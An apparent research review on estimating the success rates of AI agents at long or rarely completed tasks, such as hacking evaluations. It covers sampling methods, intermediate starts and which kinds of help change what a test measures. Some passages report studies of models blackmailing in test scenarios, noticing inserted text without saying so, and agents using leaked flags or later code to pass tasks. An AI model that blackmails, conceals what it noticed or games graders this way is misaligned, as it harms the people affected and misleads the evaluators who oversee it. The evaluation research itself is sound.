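However, the formula does not account for how many of the continuations would have worked. On a trivial step, where all of them would work, the expert picks the first and the estimate still falls by half. Ten such steps reduce it to $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, even if the agent would almost always finish the task. This happened on the simplest of the ten tasks, in which the agent submits the number 1 and then keeps doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the estimate was 0.4%, almost exactly the $1/2^8$ that eight first choices would produce.

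The method did little better on other tasks. It estimated success rates of 0.4% for the scavenger hunt and 0.2% for the freon task, but the agent had succeeded in 79% and 91% of full runs, respectively. Averaged over all ten tasks, the estimate was about 3%, while the actual rate was 58%. Højmark and colleagues left out expert-guided runs that failed, which should have pushed the estimates up, so the method's own downward bias is even stronger than these figures show.

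The estimates also cannot be corrected afterwards. A task of ten trivial steps comes to 10 bits, and a task of one difficult step, on which the expert has to go down to the 32nd continuation, comes to almost exactly the same number. The agent nearly always succeeds at the first task and presumably seldom at the second, so no formula that takes only the number of bits can give the right answer for both.

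This is a faulty version of importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. The idea is to sample from a changed process in which the event is common, then give each sample a weight to compensate. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a run $x$ under the original process and $q(x)$ its probability under the changed one, the correct weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The expert changes the process by choosing which continuation to use. When nearly every continuation would work, this choice hardly affects the chance of progress, so the step's weight should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N never assigns a weight above ½.

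### Counting the useful continuations

The same researchers proposed an alternative called the Expert Completion Ratio. The model again generates $N$ continuations at each step, but the expert counts how many of them make progress and continues from the best one. If 9 out of 10 make progress at one step and 3 out of 10 at the next, the estimate for the two steps is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. At a trivial step, all 10 make progress, so the estimate doesn't change.

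This mostly removes the penalty for long, easy tasks. With ten continuations per step and three expert-guided runs per task, the estimates averaged about 41%, with 98% for the doubling task. The estimates were still too low on eight of the ten tasks when only the final answer counted. For the freon task, the estimate was 24%, compared with 91% in full runs.

The method assumes that a continuation the expert rejects would never have led to success. This ignores agents that take a wrong turn and recover, so it makes the estimate too low. The method also assumes that the agent's later chances would be the same after any of the useful continuations. But the expert always continues from the best one, which probably makes the later steps easier than usual and the estimate too high. These errors may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

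Rare steps are still difficult to estimate. If only 1 continuation in 100 is useful, a sample of ten will contain none about 90% of the time, and the estimate for the run will then be zero. The method also takes a lot of labour. A 30-message run with ten continuations per message requires 300 expert judgements, and the expert has to be able to recognise a promising continuation.

### Better methods from rare-event estimation

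Engineers have long had to estimate the probability of failures too rare to test for directly. The milestone method closely resembles one of their techniques, subset simulation, which *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) applies to AI models. Subset simulation scores how close each sample is to the rare event and sets a series of rising thresholds for that score. If about one sample in ten passes each threshold, five thresholds reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. This takes roughly 100,000 samples, whereas direct sampling needs about ten million to estimate the probability to within 10%.

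Because the thresholds are nested, any sample that reaches the final event must have passed every lower threshold. The stages of an agent task don't have this property unless the evaluator chooses them carefully.

Subset simulation also makes small random changes to the samples that pass a threshold, to vary the starting points for the next level. Højmark and colleagues' version of the milestone method only copies the successful runs, so it is closer to fixed-level splitting, which *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses to study failures in communication networks. Whenever a simulation reaches the next level, the software saves its complete state and starts several continuations from there.

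#### Keeping every route in the estimate

Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators try weighted ensemble sampling, a method from physics and chemistry. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted it to text generation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The evaluator starts many runs with equal weights that add up to 1. At certain points, the evaluator sorts the runs into groups by how promising they look and gives each group the same number of continuations, which share the group's total weight equally. The estimated success rate is the combined weight of the runs that succeed.

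For an agent task, this could work as follows. Of 100 runs, 5 pass a checkpoint and 95 don't. The evaluator continues 50 copies from each group, drawn at random. Each copy past the checkpoint has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001, and each of the others has 0.95/50 = 0.019. If 10 of the copies past the checkpoint finish, and 1 of the others finishes by another route, the estimate is

$$10 \times 0.001 + 1 \times 0.019 = 0.029.$$

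The milestone method would have given an estimate of 5% × 20% = 1%, which leaves out successes by the other route. Here the evaluator uses the checkpoint only to allocate computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the runs, so a badly chosen checkpoint can't cause a systematic error.

It can still make the estimate very noisy. In the example, one lucky run supplies two thirds of the total. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 attempts from a given prompt. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling with the best way of grouping the partial stories, which was based at first on the model's internal representations. When they grouped the stories only by how toxic they already were, it was about 2.6 times less efficient than direct sampling,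 because a story's opening often doesn't indicate how it will end. An agent's early progress may be a similarly poor guide to its final success.

Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when the score that worked best for estimating errors in handwritten digit recognition did worse at estimating how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies another splitting method to the internal activity of language models. The method is unbiased in theory, but this version samples from a fitted approximation of that activity, so its accuracy depends on how good the approximation is.

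#### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling can also work with correct weights. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a language model so that it produces a rare event more often, then weight each output by how probable it was under the original model. This was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, in a setting where they could check the answers.

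The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That may be enough to tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event, but not from a one-in-ten-million event.

Long runs make the weights unstable, because the weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gave each token of a 1,000-token output a probability 1% higher than the altered model did, that output would get a weight of about 21,000. An agent's run may contain far more tokens. A few outputs with such large weights can determine the whole estimate. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators often don't have.

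These experiments all estimated the probability of something in a model's text or internal activity, and none had an agent complete a long task with tools. Weighted ensemble sampling seems the easiest of these methods to adapt, because it needs only the original model and a way to copy a run partway through. Copying an agent's run means copying the files, services and the rest of its environment as well as the conversation. The SWE-Shift benchmark already does this for coding tasks, so it is feasible at least when the whole environment runs inside a sandbox.

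#### When the agent can try many times

Evaluators may care less about the success rate of one attempt than about the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. For a success rate of $p$ per attempt and $k$ independent attempts, that chance is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The two-stage agent that finishes 1 time in 400 has a 92% chance of finishing at least once in 1,000 attempts. Even a very low true rate could therefore matter, and an error in estimating it would also make the predicted chance of finishing at least once wrong. If the milestone method had counted only half the successful routes and reported 1 in 800, the predicted chance would be 71%.

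Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict such results for whole sets of problems from relatively few samples. They assume that the problems' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each problem. They also sample the problems with the fewest successes more often, because nearly all the problems still unsolved after thousands of attempts have very low success rates. Their predictions for up to 10,000 attempts were more accurate than those of earlier methods on sets of maths problems, programming problems and harmful requests.

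This approach doesn't work for a single task, because the curve comes from comparing many tasks. With a set of tasks, an evaluator can use it to assign a small but positive success rate to a task the agent has never completed. But that rate is based on the agent's results on the other tasks, and it will be wrong if the uncompleted task is hard for a different reason.

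## What goes wrong when an agent is placed in a state it did not reach?

Any test of a stage that the agent never reaches by itself, including the milestone method, relies on an intermediate start. The evaluator has to prepare the environment and supply a message history, which is the record of earlier commands and replies that the language model reads before choosing its next action. This history is normally the model's only memory of the run.

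Højmark and colleagues restarted the agent from its own saved runs if it had passed the earlier stage at least once, and used human-written golden solutions if it hadn't. An evaluator can also edit the environment and the agent's history directly, for example by creating an account and inserting messages in which the agent appears to have obtained the password.

### Starts that are too good or too bad

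In the agent script task from the milestone experiments, the estimated success rate depended heavily on the starting state. GPT-3.5 had to modify a small program, run it, and modify it again depending on the output. Restarting the agent from its own poor first-stage solutions gave an estimate of 0.1%. When Højmark and colleagues reran the second stage from a golden solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The success rate in full runs was 1%.

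Both estimates use the same first-stage result, 7 passes in 100 trials, so they differ only because of the second stage. Dividing each estimate by 7% gives the agent's second-stage success rate, which is roughly 60% when it starts from the human's program and between 1% and 2% when it starts from its own. A well-written program is presumably much easier to modify again than a poorly written one.

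The golden estimate could be right. If the true rate were 4.3%, 100 full runs would produce at most one success about 7% of the time. But the choice of starting state changed the estimate roughly fortyfold, far too much for an evaluator to ignore.

Golden solutions can also make an agent look worse. A human may organise a program in a way the agent would not, and the agent then has to understand that work before it can continue. The evaluator must also decide how much of the agent's budget to count as spent on the golden solution, because an agent that begins the second stage with a full budget has an unrealistic advantage.

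### A history without mistakes

A golden solution usually contains fewer mistakes than the agent's own work, and this can affect the agent's later accuracy as well as the state of the files. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models can become less accurate when their history contains their own errors. The paper used a deliberately simple task in which the model has a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

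The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited mistake didn't automatically lower the score.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even after a history without errors, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the length of the text. It fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors still made them worse. The "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which reason at length before they answer, had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

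Self-conditioning may therefore be a smaller problem for agents built on reasoning models. However, the evidence comes from one family of models on an artificial task, and an agent attacking a network has to build on its earlier actions. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that the share of failures resembling self-conditioning ranged from about 20% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, but they caution that whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of judgement.

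The effect distorts an estimate only if the agent can continue after a mistake. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 2% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% of steps after that. Over 50 steps, a test that restores a correct history before each step predicts one mistake on average, whereas a full run would contain about 2.5. But if a single mistake ends the task, both methods give a completion rate of 36%, because the agent never acts after a mistake.

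#### The older problem in sequence learning

This problem is older than AI agents. Researchers often train text-generating models with teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words. In use, the model continues from its own words, which may include kinds of mistakes it never had to continue from in training. This mismatch is called exposure bias. ("Exposure" here means what the model sees in training, not reaching a gating checkpoint.) Sinha and colleagues mention that Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy in 2015, to teach models to correct their mistakes instead of making more of them.

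Starting every stage from a golden solution recreates the conditions of teacher forcing in an evaluation. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of test with full runs on customer-support conversations, using four fairly small models before and after fine-tuning (additional training on examples of the task). In the first kind of test, the researchers restored the correct history before each of 542 decisions. In the full runs, the models continued from their own earlier messages, and a workflow counted as complete if the model reached the end without an unresolved tool error.

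| Model | Successful decisions with the correct history, before and after fine-tuning | Exact tool calls with the correct history, after fine-tuning | Tool workflows completed from the model's own history, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 29.2% → 50.7% | 13.9% | 3 of 77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.1% → 54.6% | 18.1% | 8 of 77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.1% → 41.1% | 0.0% | 0 of 77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.5% → 44.5% | 1.8% | 0 of 77 |

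Fine-tuning raised the average success rate per decision from 28.5% to 47.7%, but the best model completed only about a tenth of the workflows that required tools. When a language model judged whether each conversation had fully met the customer's goal, none of those workflows passed. Laskar and colleagues conclude that success on single decisions does not reliably indicate success on whole workflows.

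That conclusion seems right, but the gap doesn't measure how much the restored history helped. Most of the 542 decisions were text replies, while completing a workflow depended on exact tool calls. The 77 workflows contained 166 tool calls, or about two each, and the best model got only 18.1% of them exactly right even with the correct history. At that rate, two calls would both succeed about 3% of the time, so few workflows would have succeeded even if no error had affected a later decision. The model did somewhat better than 3%, perhaps because it could retry failed calls and some workflows needed only one. The researchers also acknowledge that requiring exact calls may reject valid alternatives.

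Histories without errors can also hide improvements. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training agents on whole interactions did not consistently improve their individual actions. The benefit was larger after errors and late in long runs. Two models could therefore score the same when started from golden solutions even though one is much better at recovering from its own mistakes.

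### What the agent would have learned on the way

An agent that explores a network learns which services are running, which passwords have failed and which tools are available. If the evaluator supplies only the finished state, the agent may fail for lack of knowledge it would have gained in a full run. In Shao and colleagues' state-reuse task, for example, an agent that passes the gate by itself has already found the services and the configuration file. An agent that started just past the gate with only the hidden value might spend much of its budget finding them.

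The evaluator can add a summary of the missing knowledge, but whoever writes it knows how the task ends and will probably leave out the dead ends and include what turns out to be useful. In the state-reuse task, an agent normally finds the value among other details and has to keep track of it through later steps. If the summary points out the value, the agent learns that it matters, which makes the memory test easier. The result may then be partly assisted, even if the evaluator never intended to give a hint.

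A complete golden history might also inflate an agent's scores on later turns, because the model treats the correct earlier turns as examples to copy. Laskar and colleagues cite this concern from CONFETTI, a benchmark of conversational tool use.

The effect of a missing history depends on the task. Sinha and colleagues found that one model did better on the running total when it saw only the most recent turns. The latest total has everything needed for the next step, and the shorter history contains fewer old mistakes. They point out that this works only when a task has no long-range dependencies, which rules out many tasks that evaluators care about.

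Adding text to an agent's context can also disrupt its work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models on simple repeated steps that included keeping a written counter. Inserting blocks of text into the context disrupted the counter far more than it disrupted the processing of each item. A long briefing could have a similar effect on an agent that has to keep track of its progress, though an experiment on trivial steps can't establish that.

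### A branch the agent wouldn't choose

An intermediate start can also put the agent on a route that it rarely or never takes. In the uncertain-outcomes task of Shao and colleagues, none of the 20 runs reached a second unclear response. An evaluator could easily start the agent at that point. This would measure how the agent handles a second unclear response, but not how often it reaches one or how well it does on its usual route.

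Suppose an agent takes a rare branch in 1% of runs and completes the task in 90% of those runs. In the other 99%, it takes its usual branch and completes the task 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is 30.6%, of which the rare branch contributes 0.9 percentage points. An evaluator who started every run on the rare branch would report a success rate of 90%.

The agent may also leave the supplied branch. If it normally switches approaches after one unclear response, it may switch immediately when the evaluator starts it after two such responses. The evaluator should therefore check whether the agent stayed on the branch before treating the result as a measure of its skill there.

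### Text the agent didn't write

An accurate history can still have the wrong effect if the model wouldn't have written it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models' written reasoning. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before, and off-policy otherwise.

In the researchers' test scenarios, a model could blackmail someone or expose private information as a whistleblower. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or suggesting an alternative. The off-policy sentences came from a human, another model, or the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

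The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model went through with the act, but the on-policy sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the off-policy sentences didn't affect even the reasoning immediately around them, compared with 11% of the on-policy ones. The models often ignored an inserted sentence or soon wrote something that overrode it.

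Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than the handwritten ones. This suggests that an evaluator using the agent's own transcripts should restore each one whole, on the instance where the agent produced it. Copying part of a successful run into another run with different passwords and addresses could create a history that the agent wouldn't have written.

A longer passage can carry influences that the evaluator meant to remove. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a professor favoured it. They selected 40 cases where the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They then moved the beginning of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue from there. The more of the old reasoning they moved, the more often the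 model chose the hinted answer.

An evaluator might use a hint to get an agent past a gate, save the run, and delete the hint before restarting. The rest of the history could still reflect the hint, in which case the restarted run wouldn't be fully unassisted. This is an inference from Macar and colleagues' experiments on reasoning text, which didn't test agents restarted partway through a task.

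### Can the agent tell?

A model that recognises an altered history may stop following it, or may realise it is being tested. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues at AISI measured how well models recognise prefills. A prefill is text that someone else inserts on the model's side of a conversation, as if the model had written it. They found choices on which a model had a consistent preference, then prefilled answers that contradicted it.

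Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, with no false alarms. If half of the conversations were genuine, its accuracy would be about 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models also showed this ability with records of coding work, sometimes denying that they had written inserted turns. How often they did so depended on the set of tasks, whether the work had succeeded, and hidden differences in formatting.

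An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model reported an insertion, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it went back to its original answer. An agent could therefore abandon the evaluator's approach without reporting anything unusual, and use its remaining budget to redo the work.

These rates don't measure how often agents notice in ordinary runs. One of the prompts told the model that someone might have inserted text and asked whether they had. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) avoids such questions because models tend to answer yes to them, and instead records whether a model reacts to an altered answer unprompted. The tendency to answer yes can't explain Claude Opus 4.5's result, because that model had no false alarms. *Prefill awareness*, a shorter account of AISI's research by Africa, Souly and colleagues, describes the ability as shallow, inconsistent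 across models, and rarely visible in normal conversation.

Models seem no better at detecting changes to their private reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found very modest accuracy. The models detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own, so they probably don't have a special memory of what they wrote.

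Detection is thus probably a limited problem for now. If an agent noticed the insertion in 35% of runs and failed every one of those runs, a true success rate of 80% would be measured as 52%. That is close to a worst case, since an agent that notices may still succeed. However, newer models may notice more often, and an evaluator can't conclude that an agent didn't notice just because it never mentions the insertion.

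### Why evaluators still use intermediate starts

Runs from an intermediate start provide the only evidence about some stages. Unmodified runs can test other stages, but the evidence accumulates slowly because most of these runs end too early, whereas every run from an intermediate start tests the stage. A biased estimate can be more useful than none, as long as the evaluator has some idea of the size of the bias.

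Intermediate starts also make fair comparisons easier, because an evaluator can start two models from the same states, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested hints. But a history written by one model may suit that model better than the other.

A success is easier to interpret than a failure. If the agent finishes the later stage from a prepared state, it can do that stage from at least one state. If it fails, the cause may be a lack of skill, but it may also be missing knowledge, an unfamiliar history or a bad starting state.

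### Reducing the risks

Using several starts protects against an unusually good or bad one. Suppose an agent finishes 90% of runs from half of the possible starts and 30% from the other half, for an average of 60%. For $m$ starts with $n$ runs from each, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}(p)}{m} + \frac{\mathrm{mean}(p(1-p))}{mn}},$$

where $p$ is the success rate from a given start. A hundred runs from a single start give a standard error of about 30 percentage points. Ten runs from each of ten starts reduce it to 10 points, and one run from each of 100 starts to 5, with the same total number of runs. More repetitions from one golden solution would hardly help, because they can't show what would happen from a different one.

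The best starting states usually come from the agent's own unassisted runs. The evaluator should restore the whole environment, the unedited history and the remaining budget. This preserves the agent's own mistakes, knowledge and style, and avoids placing the agent on a path it never takes on its own. Conditioned results still have a selection problem, though, because the saved runs come mostly from instances where the agent easily gets past the early steps.

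If the agent never passes the stage unaided, the evaluator has to take the starting state from a less natural source, such as a run in which the agent had a hint, a run by another model, or a golden solution. It then helps to use at least two of these sources and report the results separately. If the agent finishes 80% of runs from each, the source probably doesn't matter much. If the results differ as widely as they did on the agent script task, averaging them would hide the most important finding.

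The most direct check is to compare restarted runs with full runs on a task where the agent sometimes passes the gate by itself. The evaluator saves each run as it passes the gate, lets the original continue, and restarts a copy from the saved state. The originals and the copies should finish about equally often. If the copies do worse, the restart has probably lost something, such as an open connection or part of the history. The evaluator can then start runs on the same instances from a golden solution, and any further difference shows the effect of that solution.

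Small differences take many runs to detect. The evaluator needs about 80 independent runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 80%. The check also covers only instances where some runs pass the gate, but the evaluator needs golden solutions most where none do. For Cooling Tower, the completed runs in May would have allowed the comparison, but only for the newer version of the model.

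## When does help change what the evaluation measures?

Take a simplified version of the state-reuse task. An agent has to find a service on a network, read a value there, do some other work, and then use the value. Unaided, the task tests this whole sequence. If the evaluator points out the service, the result depends mainly on whether the agent can remember the value and use it. If the evaluator supplies the value at the moment the agent needs it, the task tests only whether the agent can use it. (Supplying the value at the start would still test memory, so the timing of the help matters as well as its content.)

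A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support conclusions about the ability it is meant to measure, which is called its construct. All three versions can be valid, but for different constructs. Pointing out the service improves a memory test, because failures to find the service no longer count against the agent's memory. In a test of network exploration, the same help removes what the evaluator wanted to measure.

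Suppose agent A finds the service in 50% of runs, then remembers the value 90% of the time and uses it correctly 90% of the time. For agent B, the rates are 90%, 60% and 80%. If the help changes nothing else, the results are as follows.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40.5% | 43.2% |
| Service pointed out | 81% | 48% |
| Value supplied when needed | 90% | 80% |

B is slightly better at the whole task, although A has a much better memory. Someone who mistook the 81% and 48% for success rates on the original task would choose the wrong agent for it. The unaided results would also be misleading as a comparison of memory, because they make the two agents look about equal.

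Some benchmarks offer several versions of this kind from the start. API-Bank, as Zhang describes it, tests tool use at three levels: calling a tool, retrieving the right tool and calling it, and planning, retrieving and calling. WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work, gives some agents explicit instructions for a workflow, while others get only a ticket and have to look up the procedure in a knowledge base. A score on the easier version is then a result in its own right, and evaluators don't have to guess afterwards how much of the task the help removed.

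### Accommodations and modifications

Schools and licensing boards face the same question when they change an exam for a candidate with a disability. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, distinguish accommodations from modifications. One of the associations, AERA, defines both terms in its briefing slides, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*. An accommodation keeps the original construct (what the test is meant to measure) and gives scores comparable to those from the ordinary test, while a modification changes the construct, so the scores may not be comparable.

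NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025) gives the example of a student with a serious visual impairment who takes an American history exam with someone provided by the school to read the questions aloud. This is an accommodation because the exam tests history. If the exam tested how well students decode written text, the person reading aloud would be doing the task being tested.

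Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, make a related distinction between target skills, which a test is meant to measure, and access skills, which people need to demonstrate the target skills. For agents, writing commands in the format that the scaffold requires is an access skill in almost any hacking test. Knowing which service uses which protocol is an access skill if the evaluator wants to measure memory, so Shao and colleagues' message about protocols is then an accommodation. If the evaluator wants to measure how well the agent explores networks, that knowledge is a target skill and the message is a modification.

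*Keeping Score for All* (National Research Council, 2004) quotes an ideal from the researcher Haertel, in which an accommodation removes one impediment and leaves the candidate in the same position as a typical candidate taking the ordinary exam. The analogy to AI agents is limited because there is no typical agent to compare against. The nearest substitute is probably the situation in which people would use the agent. For example, the test should provide a working terminal if a real attacker would have one. But if a real attacker wouldn't know where the service is, telling the agent gives it an advantage over the attacker.

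It is also easier to separate eyesight from knowledge of history than to separate one piece of a model's technical knowledge from another. An agent that confuses two protocols may well be weak at other network tasks too, so removing the confusion could hide a symptom of the weakness the evaluator is looking for.

An evaluator also can't classify a change just by where it was made. *Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments* questions the habit of calling a change to the testing occasion an accommodation and a change to the test itself a modification, and recommends using evidence about reliability and validity instead. Extra time, for instance, is a change to the occasion, as is a larger token budget for an agent. But if a task was supposed to require finding a weakness, an agent with a hundred times the usual budget may be able to try passwords until one works.

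The rescue experiment provides evidence of this sort. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol message helped more runs reach the gate and left the success rate after the gate almost unchanged, as one would expect from a good accommodation in a memory test. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the agent still had to do the remembering, but the message created a barrier instead of removing one. Whether a change works as an accommodation can therefore depend on the model.

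### Repairing a fault or supplying an idea

Some changes repair a broken task, while others help the agent. An evaluator can distinguish them by asking whether a perfect agent would have passed the original task. If it would have failed, the change is a repair. Otherwise, the change supplies something the agent lacked. The protocol message is help, because an agent can find out the protocols by itself and often does.

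*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects faults that evaluators found by reading run logs. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, too narrow a tolerance for numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Fixing these faults is clearly a repair, because the agents had already done the work. Evaluators can usually apply the corrected grader to the old runs.

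Another of their examples is harder to classify. Researchers at Transluce improved performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% by installing Python packages missing from the default scaffold. If the agent needed the packages and had no internet access, even a perfect agent would have failed. But if it could have downloaded them or written the missing functions itself, preparing its own tools was arguably part of the task. An evaluator might reasonably install the packages anyway, on the grounds that any real user's computer would have them, but the score would then no longer measure the agent's ability to prepare its own tools.

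Limits on computation are similar. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a small token budget makes the score misleading if the benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general ability to carry out attacks. If it is meant to measure one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the score is accurate, though it may be a poor predictor of performance with a larger budget.

#### Twenty-five faulty tasks

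Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which agents help simulated airline customers and must follow a written policy. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these last eight, the grader rejected correct actions because of a data type mismatch.

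The score is the chance that an agent passes a task in all five attempts, averaged over the tasks. Excluding faulty tasks raised the average score for 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues describe the increase as capability that the original benchmark had hidden.

However, they removed the faulty tasks and did not repair them and run the agents again. Because each half of the benchmark has 25 tasks, the average on the excluded half must have been 1.6%:

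$$\frac{40.0 + 1.6}{2} = 20.8.$$

If someone repaired those 25 tasks, the average over all 50 could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. It would be 40% only if the repaired tasks were about as hard as the others. The 40% is a better measure of reliability on sound tasks than the 20.8%, but it covers a different set of tasks.

The researchers' method of finding faults could also raise the score. They began with tasks that showed warning signs, such as success rates below 5% for all agents, and they told their automated judges to flag only failed runs. A task can have a very low success rate because it is faulty or because it is hard, and removing a hard task by mistake also raises the average. Kirgis and colleagues checked every task by hand. They later learned that a team at Amazon had already flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were on their own list, so most of the faults are probably real. But nine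 tasks appear on only one of the two lists, and the two language models used as judges flagged 33 and 35 tasks. The corrected score therefore depends partly on who decides what counts as a fault.

#### When the agent refuses

It is hard to say whether helping a model past a refusal changes what the evaluation measures. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It mostly sent variations on the same apology, often through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The Institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't engaged with.

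If the evaluation is meant to measure the most that the model could do for a determined attacker, these refusals hide what it can do, and getting around them is much like fixing a broken tool. But a refusal is a valid result if the evaluation is meant to measure what an ordinary user could get the model to do, and a version of the test without refusals would measure something different.

### Help that the score doesn't show

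Agents sometimes get help that nobody intended to give. Kirgis and colleagues report that some agents working on Cybench tasks found online write-ups containing the exact flags. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, some found a later version of the code in the project's version history. A grader that checks only the final answer counts these runs as ordinary successes, so readers of the score assume the agent had no help.

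If an agent finds a published solution during a run, its score overstates how well it can find an undiscovered weakness by itself, because no write-up exists for such a weakness. The run still shows some ability, since real attackers can also use search engines and save effort by finding published solutions.

Counting every successful run that used a write-up as a failure would be too strict, because the agent might have solved the task without it. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed and 15 of those 60 used a write-up. If the other 85 runs were unaffected, the unaided success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 60%. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to block access to the write-ups and run those tasks again.

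The name of a score can also obscure the help an agent received. Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reports whole-task success, but the agent never carries out a task from beginning to end. Zhang explains that the agent predicts each action separately, from a recorded web page and the correct history of earlier actions. A task counts as a success if every prediction is right.

Giving agents prepared material raises a similar problem. In SkillsBench, agents received skills that people had selected for each task, and the average pass rate across 18 configurations rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. In the three configurations where agents had to write their own skills, they did worse than with no skills. The 50.5% is therefore a fair estimate of what agents can do when someone else prepares them well, but it is not evidence that agents can prepare themselves.

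### Stating exactly what a result estimates

Drug trials have similar ambiguities. Some patients stop taking the treatment, switch to another or need additional medicine, and a result means little until the researchers specify how they count these patients. The International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulation between countries, completed a guideline on this in 2019. The American edition, FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), recommends that researchers define the estimand, the exact treatment effect they want to estimate, before they design the trial.

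Zhang lists five attributes of an estimand under the guideline: the treatment, the population, the outcome variable, the handling of intercurrent events, and the summary over the population. The table gives these attributes for the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medium version of the state-reuse task.

| | End-to-end result | Conditioned result | Assisted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Original task, scaffold and limits | The same | The same, plus the protocol message after the second command |
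| Population | All instances that the task's generator can produce | Unmodified runs that saw the value | All instances that the generator can produce |
| Outcome variable | Whether the run finishes the task | The same | The same |
| Intercurrent events | Missing the gate or reaching a limit counts as failure | Runs that miss the gate drop out; reaching a limit after it counts as failure | Missing the gate or reaching a limit counts as failure |
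| Summary | Share of runs that finish: 63/90 (70%) | Share of runs that finish: 63/65 (97%) | Share of runs that finish: 86/92 (93%) |

The conditioned result (97%) and the assisted result (93%) differ in treatment, population and the handling of intercurrent events, even though the numbers are close. The 97% describes only runs in which the agent found the value without help. The 93% covers every run and counts those that miss the gate as failures, but it includes the message in the treatment. An evaluator can decide to send the message, but the 97% doesn't describe anything a user could choose to do, because nobody can decide that a run will reach the gate unaided.

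Each of these success rates is for a single condition. To describe the effect of the message, the treatment row also has to include the condition it is compared with, because the gain over the placebo differs from the gain over no message.

#### What would have happened otherwise

The guideline describes several strategies for intercurrent events. Counting a run that misses the gate as a failure is a composite strategy, because the event becomes part of the outcome. Reporting how many steps an agent completed before it got stuck resembles a while-on-treatment strategy, which uses only what happened before the event.

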